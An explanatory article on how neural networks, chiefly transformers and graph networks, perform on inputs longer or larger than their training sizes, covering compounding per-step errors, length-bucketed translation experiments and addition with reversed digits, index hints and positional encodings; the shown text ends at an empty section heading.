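# Testing neural models on problems larger than those they were trained on

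## What it means to test a model beyond its training sizes

Many neural networks accept inputs of varying size, so a network trained to add short numbers, or trained on small graphs, can also process longer numbers or larger graphs. If its answers stay as good as before, the network shows *size generalisation*, or *length generalisation* when its input is a sequence. This is useful because large examples are harder to train on and to label. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, are motivated by the amount of computation needed to train language models on long sequences. For graphs, Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, point out that labelling a large example may require solving a large and hard optimisation problem.

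Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30 million additions of numbers with 1 to 40 digits. They tested it on numbers with up to 100 digits, using 1,000 additions per length, and the best of ten training runs got over 98% right at 100 digits. In this experiment, each addition is an *instance*, one concrete problem given to the model. The *size measure* is the number of digits, though one could equally count the symbols on the page, about 120 for a 40-digit sum written out with its answer. The sizes in the training data, 1 to 40, form the *training range*, and 40 is the *training maximum*. Dividing a test size by the training maximum gives the *extrapolation factor*, which is 2.5 at 100 digits.

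The 1,000 additions at one length form a *bucket*, a group of test instances whose sizes fall in one interval and which are scored together. Buckets can be much wider. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) has three, in multiples of the training maximum M: 0 to M, M + 1 to 2M, and 2M + 1 to 3M. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains on lengths below 20 and summarises lengths from 20 to 60 together. A score near 50% over that interval could come from a model that is always right up to length 40 and always wrong beyond it, or from one that gets half the answers right at every length. Narrow buckets make it possible to plot accuracy against size. Any fall along that curve is a *drop-off*, and a drop-off that is abrupt at a particular size, especially just above the training maximum, is a *cliff*.

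### Why one network takes inputs of any size

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. It turns each token (a piece of text, or here a digit) into a vector, and its layers alternate two operations. In attention, each position compares its vector with those at other positions and takes an average weighted toward the better matches. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, using the same weights at every position. The model outputs one symbol at a time and adds each to the input for the next. No weight matrix in these layers has a dimension that depends on sequence length, so a longer input only means more vectors to compare.

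A model that can accept a longer input may still handle it poorly. Attention alone takes little account of order, so designers usually add a *positional encoding*, which marks each token's position. Vaswani and colleagues built theirs from sine waves, partly because it "may allow the model to extrapolate" to longer sequences. Press and colleagues tested this on a language model trained on 512-token sequences. Its predictions improved with up to about 20 extra tokens, held steady up to about 50, and then got worse. The main alternative at the time was to learn a separate vector for each position, so a model trained that way on 512-token sequences has no vector for position 513.

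A *graph neural network* works on nodes joined by edges, and each node starts with a vector. In the version that Yehudai and colleagues analyse, each layer multiplies a node's own vector by one weight matrix and its neighbours' vectors by another, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The layer uses the same two matrices for every node. For a question about the whole graph, a final *readout* sums the vectors of all nodes. The network can therefore take any number of nodes or neighbours, but a node with far more neighbours than any in training will receive a sum unlike any that occurred in training.

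### What an ordinary test set leaves out

Developers usually check a trained model on a held-out test set, drawn in the same way as the training data but kept out of training. For the addition model, this set consists of new sums of 1 to 40 digits, so it never tests longer ones, however many sums it contains. A program that adds correctly at every length would get the same score on it as one that adds correctly up to 40 digits and prints zeros after that. Theorists use *length complexity* to measure how long inputs must be to reveal such differences. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the string length that suffices to tell apart any two different rules whose descriptions stay below a given size.

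Real training runs can produce models that perform alike within the training range but differ beyond it. Zhou and colleagues trained ten models on the same data in the same order, starting from different random weights. All ten were perfect within the training range, but their accuracy beyond it varied widely. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained one-layer models on strings of up to 51 bits and chose which version to keep using only accuracy at length 51. At ten times that length, models whose task was to return the first bit still scored 100%. Models that had to return the bit at a position named in the input averaged about 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

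D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many models with equally good held-out scores, and they show that such models can behave very differently on other data. They also distinguish two kinds of test that are easy to confuse when studying size. A stratified evaluation sorts an existing test set into groups and compares them, while a shifted evaluation draws new instances from a different distribution. Grouping the 1-to-40-digit sums by length is a stratified evaluation, and it can expose a drop in performance inside the training range. Testing the model on 41-digit sums requires a shifted evaluation.

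### Three explanations of a drop-off

If the curve falls, one explanation is that the model never learned to handle sizes above the training maximum. Training rewarded only correct answers on up to 40 digits, and the model may depend on something that stops working beyond that, such as positions that appeared in training. Zhu and Chiang quantify this idea by asking what fraction of a bounded region of parameter settings solves a task exactly on every input of length n. The fraction does not shrink as n grows if the task is to return the first bit, but it shrinks like 1/n³ if the task is to look up a named position. In the second case, inputs ten times as long leave roughly a thousandth of the settings, so a setting that is just good enough at length 51 will probably fail at length 510. Further training on the same lengths may not help. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*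 (2026), transformers trained with the usual weight decay (a penalty on large weights) did best on long inputs after some 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then got worse. The paper's hypothesis is that they overfit to the training length.

Larger instances may also be harder for any solver. There are far more possible routes through 100 cities than through 20, and a person adding 100-digit numbers by hand has more chances to slip. One way to check for this is to test another solver on the same instances. *GraphUniverse* (2025) trained three network designs to count triangles in graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 700. All three solved the task in the training range, but on the larger graphs GIN failed while GPS and NSD kept their performance. The larger graphs were therefore not too hard for a network trained on the same sizes.

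The remaining explanation is that the measurement changes with size. Researchers usually score additions by *exact match*, which counts an answer as correct only if every part of it is right. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* also requires the symbol that ends the answer to be correct. A 100-digit answer has more digits to get wrong than a 10-digit answer, and a single wrong digit makes either one count as wrong. Zhou and colleagues examined the mistakes in 100-digit sums, leaving out two runs with almost no correct answers, and found that over 90% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit.

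### How small errors compound

The effect of exact match is easy to calculate in an idealised case. Take an instance that needs n steps, say one for each digit of the answer, and suppose the model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happens at the others. Probabilities of independent events multiply. Two steps both come out right with probability p × p, and all n with probability

exact match = pⁿ.

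| Steps (n) | Exact match, p = 0.99 | Natural logarithm of that | Exact match, p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | −0.20 | 98% |
| 40 | 67% | −0.40 | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | −1.01 | 90% |
| 200 | 13% | −2.01 | 82% |

If a model gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, exact match falls from 82% to 13% as the number of steps n grows, even though its accuracy per step hasn't changed. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the bound pⁿ ≤ e^(−εn), where ε = 1 − p is the error rate per step. The two sides are close when ε is small, so exact match is down to about 37% once n reaches 1/ε.

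The formula can also be solved for the length at which exact match falls to a chosen level s, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives as ln s / ln p. For s = 50%, this is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 693 at p = 0.999. A gain of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy, hardly visible on a test of short instances, therefore makes this length about ten times greater.

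### Telling a smooth decline from a cliff

A plot with few points can make the smooth curve pⁿ look as if it drops suddenly. Suppose a model with per-step accuracy p = 0.999 is trained on problems of up to 40 steps and tested at 10, 20, 40 and 1,000 steps. It scores 99%, 98%, 96% and 37%. If these scores are plotted as four evenly spaced points, the model seems to fail as soon as it leaves its training range, although p is the same beyond 40 steps as before.

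*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes a similar argument about model size. It argues that certain abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get bigger partly because exact-match scoring turns a smooth improvement per token into a sharp one. When the GPT-3 family's answers to four-digit addition problems were scored by the number of wrong tokens instead, the jumps became gradual changes. The paper also reports that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answer grew from one digit to five, much as pⁿ predicts.

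Two plots distinguish the cases. The first shows the logarithm of exact match against n. Since ln(pⁿ) = n ln p, a constant p gives a straight line through the origin, as in the third column of the table. If p is instead 0.99 on instances of up to 40 steps and 0.95 on longer ones, exact match falls from 67% at 40 steps to 12% at 41, and its logarithm drops from −0.40 to −2.10. This plot becomes unusable when n is large enough that exact match is often measured as zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. At p = 0.99, exact match falls to one in a thousand near 690 steps, and beyond that a bucket of 1,000 instances will often contain no correct answers.

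The second plot shows *per-step accuracy*, the share of steps that are right when all earlier steps are right. It is flat for the smooth model and drops at 41 for the other. One can estimate it by taking the nth root of exact-match accuracy on problems with n steps, which assumes that every step is equally likely to be right. One can also measure it directly by giving the model the correct earlier steps and scoring the next one.

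Some jumps remain when exact match is replaced with a continuous score. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained addition models on up to 35 digits and tested them on 40, using hundreds of seeds (a *seed* is the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data). At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. To see whether exact match had created the split, they instead measured the highest loss on any token when the model is given the correct earlier tokens. The two groups remained, so in this case the split reflects a difference between the models.

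### When the steps are not independent

Even without the independence assumption, exact match equals p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each factor is the accuracy at that step given that all earlier steps were right. But replacing all these factors with a single p may be wrong.

The formula pⁿ, which gives exact match over n steps from per-step accuracy p, fails when instances differ in difficulty. If half the instances have p = 1 and half have p = 0.98, the average is 0.99, but exact match at 100 steps is 57% instead of 37%, because the errors are concentrated in the harder half. A plot of the logarithm of exact match against n therefore flattens as n grows. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) also considers the formula too pessimistic for transformers, which can attend to their earlier output, and cites evidence that error rates can fall at some points in a sequence.

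A model's accuracy on each step can also decline as problems get longer. Sinha and colleagues had language models keep a running sum over many turns, and accuracy per turn fell. They then varied the share of mistakes in the history and found that more mistakes led to more new ones, except in models that reason before answering. This effect matters less for exact match, because the first mistake already fails the instance. More relevant to exact match, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even when the history had no errors.

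Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested the constant-p formula on letter replacement, addition and a multiplication task from quantum mechanics, and rejected it for all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high and then fell faster than pⁿ. One law that fits is exp(−β₀nαⁿ⁻¹), in which the error rate per step starts at β₀ and grows by a factor α with each unit of length. With β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.05, exact match is 95% at 20 steps, 76% at 40, 34% at 60 and 2% at 80. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the constant-p formula fits badly, in tests with some 200,000 prompts. They propose that accuracy plateaus and then declines as a power of the length, which at very long lengths is slower than pⁿ. Both papers describe a plateau, but they disagree about how accuracy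 falls at lengths far beyond it, where correct answers are rare and there is little data.

A logarithmic plot can bend sharply even when no training maximum is nearby. Hou and colleagues measured bends at lengths between 7 and 344 in commercial models whose training sizes are not public. Such a bend is evidence that skill per step changes with length. Connecting it with the training range requires knowing where that range ends and finding the bend there.

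## Text editing and translation trained on one band of lengths

Researchers who train their own model can change the training sizes and see whether a bend in the accuracy curve moves too. *Sequence Length is a Domain* (Variš and Bojar, 2021) does this for editing short strings and for translating English into Czech. Its models are now dated, being small transformers close to the original 2017 design, trained from scratch on one task. The experiment is still an unusually clear control because it withheld short inputs from training as well as long ones.

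### Editing strings of 11 to 15 characters

Variš and Bojar used six tasks on strings of 0s and 1s: copying the string, reversing it, adding a given character at the start or end, and removing one from the start or end. They trained a separate network for each task on 28,000 strings of 11 to 15 characters, then tested it by exact match on 1,000 new strings of the same lengths, 1,000 shorter ones and 1,000 longer ones. They also trained a seventh network on all six tasks together.

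| Task | 0–10 characters | 11–15 (trained) | 16–20 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 62.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Add at the end | 59.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Add at the beginning | 41.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Remove the first | 52.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Remove the last | 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Reverse | 0% | 84.4% | 0% |
| All six, one network | 15.8% | 97.5% | 1.0% |

The networks also failed on strings shorter than those they were trained on (left-hand column), even though shorter strings need fewer steps. Difficulty that grows with length therefore can't be the only cause of the failures on longer strings (right-hand column). The networks had learned something that worked only at the lengths they were trained on. For reversal, 84.4% at around 13 characters corresponds to a per-step accuracy of about 0.987, and the formula pⁿ then predicts about 90% at 8 characters and 79% at 18, but the network got none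 right in either bucket. The network that removed the last character was perfect on its training lengths but got only one short string in a thousand right.

Difficulty may still play some part, because the model kept some of its accuracy on four of the six tasks with short strings but on none with long ones. The asymmetry may also arise because a 10-character string uses only positions that occurred in training, while a 20-character string also has new ones, whose effect depends on the positional encoding. A short string requires the model to end its answer earlier than it did in training.

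The percentages in the left-hand column are less reliable than they look. Only 2,047 different strings have ten characters or fewer, and three quarters of those have nine or ten. Unless the sampling evened out the lengths, most of the "short" strings are just below the training range, and the network that scored 62.6% on copying could have failed on every five-character string. Each figure also comes from one network trained with a single seed. The zeros for long strings are more reliable because they recur in all six single-task networks.

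### One translation model for each length

Variš and Bojar split CzEng 2.0, a large English–Czech corpus, into buckets by the number of tokens on the Czech side and trained one translation model on each.

| Czech tokens per sentence | Sentence pairs (millions) | Tokens, both languages (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 30.9 | 375 |
| 11–20 | 18.0 | 503 |
| 21–30 | 7.5 | 362 |
| 31–40 | 3.9 | 269 |
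| 41–50 | 2.3 | 199 |
| 51–60 | 1.2 | 133 |
| 61–70 | 0.7 | 87 |
| 71–80 | 0.4 | 60 |

The test sentences came from news and were sorted in the same way. Each model did best near its own training length and worse as the test sentences became shorter or longer, mainly because models trained on short sentences wrote translations that were too short and models trained on long sentences wrote translations that were too long. In the extreme case, the model trained on sentences of 71 to 80 tokens translated sentences of up to 10 tokens into output about ten times as long as the reference translation.

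One test sentence is about a company that doesn't collect its mail and closed its headquarters in Žižkov, a part of Prague, more than six years ago. The model trained on sentences of 1 to 10 tokens wrote fairly fluent Czech but left out the place and the date. The model trained on sentences of 51 to 60 tokens translated the whole sentence, then translated most of it again.

The bucket of shortest sentences has 77 times as many sentence pairs as the bucket of longest sentences, but only about six times as many tokens. Variš and Bojar warn that the two models for the longest sentences may be weak simply because they had little data. But the amount of data can't explain the overall pattern. The model for 1 to 10 tokens had about 26 times as many pairs as the model for 51 to 60, and still did worse on sentences of 51 to 60 tokens.

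Sorting the corpus by the length of the English sentence gave a less clear result. The model trained on 11 to 20 tokens beat the model trained on 1 to 10 tokens on the shortest test sentences. English sentences of the same length have Czech translations of different lengths, so neighbouring buckets overlapped in output length, the measure that mattered. A poorly chosen size measure can therefore obscure a real effect.

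Variš and Bojar also took a model trained on all lengths and continued its training on a single bucket of English lengths. It got worse at the other lengths, especially the longer ones. A model can therefore fail at a length it was trained on earlier if later training leaves that length out. This matters for language models because developers usually train them on general text, then fine-tune them on narrower data.

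### Long examples made from short sentences

Long sentences can contain dependencies that short ones cannot, such as a verb whose subject is thirty words earlier, and a model trained on short sentences has not seen them. To separate the effect of length from the effect of these dependencies, Variš and Bojar built artificial training examples of 51 to 60 tokens by joining short sentences end to end. Each example contained on average six sentences of 1–10 tokens, three of 11–20 tokens or two of 21–30 tokens.

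Models trained on joined sentences from the two longer buckets did about as well as the model trained on genuine sentences of 51 to 60 tokens. So the short-sentence models had mostly lacked practice in writing outputs of that length. The model trained on very short sentences joined six at a time did worse on test sentences longer than 40 tokens. Variš and Bojar suggest that it never learned to connect words more than about ten tokens apart.

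The comparison unfairly favours the joined data. If every sentence in a bucket went into the joined examples, there were between 3.75 and 6 million joined examples, against 1.2 million genuine ones, so some of the quality may have come from the extra data.

### Reading a BLEU score across buckets

Variš and Bojar scored the translations with BLEU, which counts how many words and short word sequences in the output also occur in a human reference translation, and penalises output that is too short. They warn that BLEU scores from different length buckets are not directly comparable, partly because each bucket holds different sentences and partly because of how the score works. Long news sentences may cover different topics from short ones, and the human translators may have translated them more freely. A word in the output is also more likely to match a long reference by chance.

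When scores are plotted against test length with one line per model, both the sentences and their length change along each line, so a drop in score may not be due to length. Comparing models at the same test length avoids this problem because they are all tested on the same sentences. Suppose a model scores 25 on 20-token sentences and 15 on 60-token sentences. If a model trained on all lengths scores 24 and 14, the drop probably comes from the sentences themselves. If it scores 24 and 23, the first model has a problem with long sentences. The Czech results remain valid under this comparison. At each test length, the two best models were the one trained on the whole corpus and the one trained on that length.

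The string tasks largely avoid the problem, since every string has one right answer and copying means the same thing at every length.

### Rare lengths below the training maximum

In the string experiment, the training data cuts off sharply at 15 characters, but text collected from the web has no sharp cutoff. CzEng 2.0 contains some extremely long Czech "sentences", which Variš and Bojar attribute to imperfect filtering. A few such outliers can set the training maximum, so a test sentence may be well below that maximum and still have a length that is very rare in the training data.

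In *How Effective are State Space Models for Machine Translation?*, Pitorro, Vasylenko and colleagues (2024) compared transformers with state-space models, which read a sequence by updating a memory of fixed size instead of comparing all positions with each other. They trained the models on 6 million German–English sentence pairs averaging 58 tokens and tested them on whole paragraphs. Quality fell for all the models on long inputs, including the longest bucket, 257 tokens and up. Pitorro and colleagues concluded that this test had not measured extrapolation, because a histogram of the training lengths showed that the data contained a few examples that long, even though 257 tokens is six standard deviations above the training average.

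They then built a test that included passages longer than those in training, using 2,200 passages from TED talks of up to about 2,000 tokens. Each plot marks the length bucket that contains the longest training example. Translation quality fell sharply from 769 tokens on for three of the models trained from scratch, including a modern transformer. A fourth, which combines state-space layers with attention to the source text, kept its quality beyond the training maximum.

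Before that, Pitorro and colleagues had also changed the training lengths. They kept about half of the training examples as they were and built the rest by joining five or ten random ones, which raised the average length to 171 or 312 tokens. All the models then scored higher on long paragraphs, although some trained on the longer mixture got slightly worse on short inputs. As Variš and Bojar had also found, the lengths at which the models scored well shifted with the lengths in the training data. Each result comes from a single training run, and Pitorro and colleagues note that they did not control for how hard the texts in each length bucket were to translate.

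The position of the drop also depends on the task. In *DTT*, Dargahi Nobari and Rafiei (2023) trained a model on inputs of 8 to 35 characters to convert table entries from one format to another, such as a full name to a user name. When the task was to cut out part of the input, the model was nearly perfect up to the length of most of its training samples, then declined. A version trained on 5 to 60 characters showed no such decline. The model could replace one character with another at almost any length. On harder tasks, accuracy was already falling at lengths that were common in training, which Dargahi Nobari and Rafiei attribute to early mistakes that spoil the characters after them. The drop matched a limit in the training lengths only when the first model cut out part of the input, and that limit was the length where most samples ended, not the length of the longest sample.

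### Long documents and current language models

Language models now translate whole documents, but automatic scoring can become unreliable at lengths the models still translate well. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) examined metrics that rate translations without a reference. Their performance held steady up to 256 tokens of source text and then fell quickly, because most of them accept only 512 tokens of source and translation combined. A drop in such a metric's scores on longer texts could therefore come from the metric rather than the translation.

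Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, avoided this by splitting each translation into sentences, matching them with the source sentences and scoring the pairs. Unmatched sentences got the worst possible score. The researchers had seven open-weight models translate one Chinese book into English in segments of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. The models translated the same text at every length, which also removes the objection that different buckets hold different sentences.

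Most of the models got much worse at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, largely because they left out text or added some. EuroLLM-9B, given 4,000 tokens, summarised the text instead of translating it. Qwen2.5-72B stayed fairly stable and even improved slightly up to 4,000 tokens, so the long segments were not too hard for every model. The omissions and additions resemble the errors of the Czech models that wrote too little or too much, but the resemblance is only suggestive because nobody varied the training lengths in this test, which also used only one book.

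Splitting the input into chunks often helps. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) tested language models on matching classical texts with their English translations, a task in which the output has to reproduce the entire English text. A single request to the model recovered 71.5% on whole documents, while all three methods in the comparison reached 93.4% to 93.6% on chunks of about 850 words. The gap could mean that long outputs are harder or that they are rare in training, and a test that changes only the input length can't show which explanation is correct.

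To do so, one has to vary training and test lengths separately, and Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc2FRC*, come close. Citing Variš and Bojar among others, they cut documents into chunks of 256 to 512 tokens for both training and testing. One of their models, Tower-7B, shows the two effects side by side when it translates TED talks into English:

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
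| Whole documents | Whole documents | 17.2 |
| Whole documents | Chunks | 31.6 |
| Chunks | Chunks | 63.1 |

The second row is much better than the first, though it should be worse if only matching lengths mattered. This model therefore handles long outputs poorly even after training on whole documents. The improvement from the second row to the third is larger still and is consistent with a length mismatch, though training on chunks may help in other ways too. Keeping strictly to the 256–512 band adds little. Simpler chunking, which can leave a short piece at the end of each document, came within about two points on these talks. On a new collection of news articles and interviews, all the chunking methods scored about the same.

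*DocHPLT* (2025) also found that longer training examples help only up to a point. Translation improved as the training chunks grew from one sentence to ten, but training on full documents gave worse results than training on ten-sentence chunks. On another test set, whose documents are about half as long, models trained with less context sometimes did better. *DocHPLT* hypothesizes that document length acts like a domain, which is the claim in Variš and Bojar's title.

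Classification removes output length from the picture, because the answer is a label however long the document is. Perełkiewicz, Dadas and colleagues (2026), in *Polish ModernBERT*, built models that read up to 8,192 tokens of Polish and reported scores by length, averaged over several fine-tuning runs. Two of the tasks show how different the curves can be for the smaller of their long-input models:

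| Task | Shortest bucket | Second | Third | Longest bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal area of a US Supreme Court opinion | 81.2% (up to 2K tokens) | 80.4% (2K–4K) | 87.0% (4K–6K) | 85.4% (over 6K) |
| Whether a claim agrees with a plot summary | 93.0% (up to 512 tokens) | 92.1% (512–1K) | 88.5% (1K–2K) | 80.4% (over 2K) |

Performance declines steadily with length on the plot summaries but not on the court opinions. This may be because the plot-summary task puts the claim at the start of the input, while the evidence for or against it usually comes from the second half of the summary, so a longer summary puts more text between them. The subject of a court opinion is probably recognisable from many passages.

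The histogram check suggests another explanation, which Perełkiewicz and colleagues do not test. In the test set, 58% of the court opinions are in the longest bucket, compared with 8% of the plot summaries. If the training documents are distributed the same way, the model trained on about 4,300 opinions of over 6,000 tokens but only about 360 summaries of over 2,000. The longest summaries may therefore be harder, rarer in training, or both, and the test set has only 101 of them with which to settle this.

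## Addition learned from short numbers

Addition is a good test of size generalisation because the method is known and a short program can generate sums of any length with guaranteed correct answers. One adds the two digits in each column, starting from the right, plus any carry from the previous column, then writes the last digit of the result and carries the rest. Each digit has ten possible values and the carry has two, so the method has 200 cases. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, points out that all 200 occur in the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Those sums therefore include every step that a 100-digit sum requires, so if a model trained on them fails on three-digit numbers, the reason isn't a missing addition fact.

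The example also shows that the training data don't determine a single operation. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, recall the philosopher Saul Kripke's thought experiment about "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, their past answers fit both operations equally well. In the same way, sums of up to 40 digits fit both addition and an operation that differs from it only for sums of 41 digits or more.

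### One digit past the training maximum

For each digit of the answer, a transformer has to find the two digits in the matching column and then add them with the carry. Finding them is the harder part. Suppose both numbers have n digits, each character is one token, and every number is written with its units digit first. The first number fills positions 1 to n, the plus sign is at n + 1, the second number fills n + 2 to 2n + 1, and the equals sign is at 2n + 2. When the model predicts an answer digit, the matching digit of the second number is always n tokens before the latest token, and the matching digit of the first number is 2n + 1 tokens before it. In training on numbers of up to 10 digits, these distances never exceed 10 and 21. Adding two 11-digit numbers requires distances of 11 and 23, and the answer can run to position 36, while the last position in training was 33.

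A model can therefore have learned all 200 cases correctly and still apply them to the wrong digits. Zhou and colleagues found this in models trained on sums of up to 10 digits. When given 11-digit sums, the models often added digits next to the correct ones. The researchers then wrote the matching digits side by side so the models didn't have to search for them. The models then made a similar error in the answer, putting results one place off.

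To separate the effect of unfamiliar digit positions from that of harder arithmetic, Shintani trained a very small transformer on all the two-digit sums, written with leading zeros as in 49+07=056. It got 92% of them right. Shintani then wrote the same sums in a three-digit layout, as 049+007=0056, and the score fell to 0.08%. When the training data included this wider layout, the score on it rose to 44%, but the score on even the easiest genuine three-digit sums stayed at zero, so unfamiliar positions were not the only obstacle. One reason for this failure is that the hundreds digit of a two-digit sum is always 0 or 1, and further tests indicated that models trained this way treat the hundreds place as a marker for a carry.

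Pretrained language models can fail just as abruptly. Barman and colleagues fine-tuned several small open models on addition and tested them a few digits beyond the training maximum:

| Model | Training maximum | Within the training range | 1–2 digits beyond | 3–4 digits beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
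| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, column positions | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Accuracy drops abruptly in these results. If Llama's errors had compounded at a constant rate per digit, its accuracy would have been about 90% on 17 digits. In the last row, each digit is also labeled with its column number, which identifies the digits that belong together but not how to add them. The large improvement from these labels supports the view that finding the column is the main difficulty, although accuracy still halves within two more digits.

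Longer sums place tokens at new positions and related tokens at new distances from each other. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, changed only the distances. They kept every input at 256 tokens and trained models to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. Accuracy fell at delays outside that range, although the models had seen every position in training, so new distances alone can cause failure.

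### Rewriting the sum

Two common remedies change how the sum is written. Here they are applied to 42 + 39 = 81:

| Format | The sum as the model sees it |
|---|---|
| Standard | 42+39=81 |
| Reversed | 24+93=18 |
| Index hints | a4b2+a3b9=a8b1 |
| Reversed, with index hints | a2b4+a9b3=a1b8 |

To answer 42 + 39 in the standard format, the model has to write the 8 of 81 first. That digit is 8 rather than 7 because 2 + 9 produces a carry, so the model has to work out the carry before it writes anything. In a 40-digit sum, the first digit of the answer can depend on all 40 columns. Reversing the numbers puts the columns in the order used to add by hand. The model adds 2 and 9 and writes 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carry and writes 8. Each step needs only two digits and any carry from the step before.

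Index hints are labels placed before the digits, and digits in the same column get the same label. After writing the label b in the bottom row of the table, the model can search for the earlier b's and read the digits that follow them, 4 and 3. It does not have to count, so the distance to those digits matters much less. Zhou and colleagues used an ordered set of 102 labels and began labelling each training sum at a random point in the set. A 40-digit sum might use labels 50 to 90, so the model practised with all the labels although it never saw a sum long enough to need them all. The set also limits how long the numbers can be, since 102 labels cannot mark the columns of a 150-digit number.

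Without the hints, models trained on up to 40 digits failed on longer sums with all four positional encodings, and two of the encodings did badly even at 40 digits. Reversal helped with every encoding. The success at 100 digits was therefore on sums written in a special notation, which someone has to add to the input beforehand.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues introduced index hints in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* and offer a reason why the notation matters. They conjecture that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short program in the language RASP solves the task at every length. RASP is built from operations that transformers can perform, and matching labels takes few of them.

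### Encoding the positions

The other remedies change the positional encoding. The sine waves and learned vectors described earlier are *absolute* encodings, which give each position its own vector. A longer sum therefore requires vectors that the model never used in training.

*Rotary* encoding (RoPE), which most large language models use, rotates the vectors before attention compares them. It rotates a vector at position i by an angle iθ and one at position j by jθ, so the comparison depends on the difference, (i − j)θ. Shifting the whole sum along the line therefore leaves the comparisons within it unchanged, but looking back 23 positions is still new to a model whose training required looking back at most 21.

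*Additive relative* encodings leave the vectors alone and add a number to each attention score, depending on the distance. ALiBi, the method that Press and colleagues proposed in *Train Short, Test Long*, subtracts r|i − j|, so that more distant tokens count for less. FIRE instead passes the ratio

log(c(i − j) + 1) / log(c·max(L, i) + 1)

through a small learned network, where c and L are also learned. The distance i − j can't exceed the position i, so the ratio stays between 0 and 1 however long the input is. Take the unlabelled reversed sum again, with c = 1 and L small. At the equals sign, the matching digit of the second number is n tokens back at position 2n + 2. The ratio is 0.84 for n = 40 and 0.87 for n = 100, a small change for a distance that has more than doubled.

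A transformer that generates text can also be built without positional encoding. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, and this asymmetry gives the model some information about order.

*Randomised positions* can be combined with several of these. The eight characters of 42+39=81 would normally have positions 1 to 8. During training they might instead get 5, 19, 20, 44, 71, 90, 133 and 160, chosen at random from a range longer than any test input and kept in increasing order. By the end of training, the model has used the high position numbers that long sums need.

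With reversed digits and index hints, Zhou and colleagues got nearly perfect results at 100 digits using FIRE with randomised positions. Their best runs with rotary encoding, no encoding or Kerple, another additive method, got visibly worse beyond 60 digits. However, randomised positions made Kerple worse. Inserting filler tokens at random between the digits helped rotary encoding and Kerple but harmed FIRE and models without an encoding. Ranking the encodings therefore makes little sense without naming the data format. In copying experiments by Nevermann and Gros, which did not include FIRE, models without an encoding usually did better than those with rotary or ALiBi.

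Another method, from *Position Coupling* (2024), gives digits in the same column the same position number, so 2, 9 and 1 in the example share one number and 4, 3 and 8 share the next. A one-layer transformer trained this way on numbers of up to 160 digits did very well on 500-digit numbers.

### From 40 digits to 100

When Zhou and colleagues published their results in 2024, the earlier transformers they compared with had reached extrapolation factors between 1.0 and 1.5 on addition. Theirs reached 2.5, counting the best of ten runs, which scored over 98% at 100 digits. The factor depended heavily on the training maximum:

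| Training maximum | Training examples | Longest sums handled well | Extrapolation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 120 million | 10 digits | 1.0 |
| 20 digits | 60 million | 25 digits | 1.25 |
| 30 digits | 40 million | 45 digits | 1.5 |
| 40 digits | 30 million | 100 digits | 2.5 |

The models trained on shorter sums had more examples, so a lack of data doesn't explain why they did worse. Someone who tried this method only with 10-digit training data would have concluded that it doesn't extrapolate at all. In *Position Coupling*, too, training on up to 40 or 80 digits was not enough for 500-digit sums. An extrapolation factor measured at one training maximum may therefore not hold at another.

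Larger models were not reliably better. A network with 5 million parameters reached 80% at 100 digits, more than one with 268 million.

The ten runs behind the 98% figure, which varied so widely beyond the training range, differed only in their starting weights. To test whether data order also matters, Zhou and colleagues trained 15 more models, combining three sets of starting weights with five data orders. Results varied considerably between data orders even when the starting weights were the same, so varying only one source of randomness, as the ten-run comparison did, can understate the total spread. Some starting weights did well with almost any order, and the researchers compare them to lucky lottery tickets, but three sets are too few to show how common such weights are.

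### Two clusters of training runs

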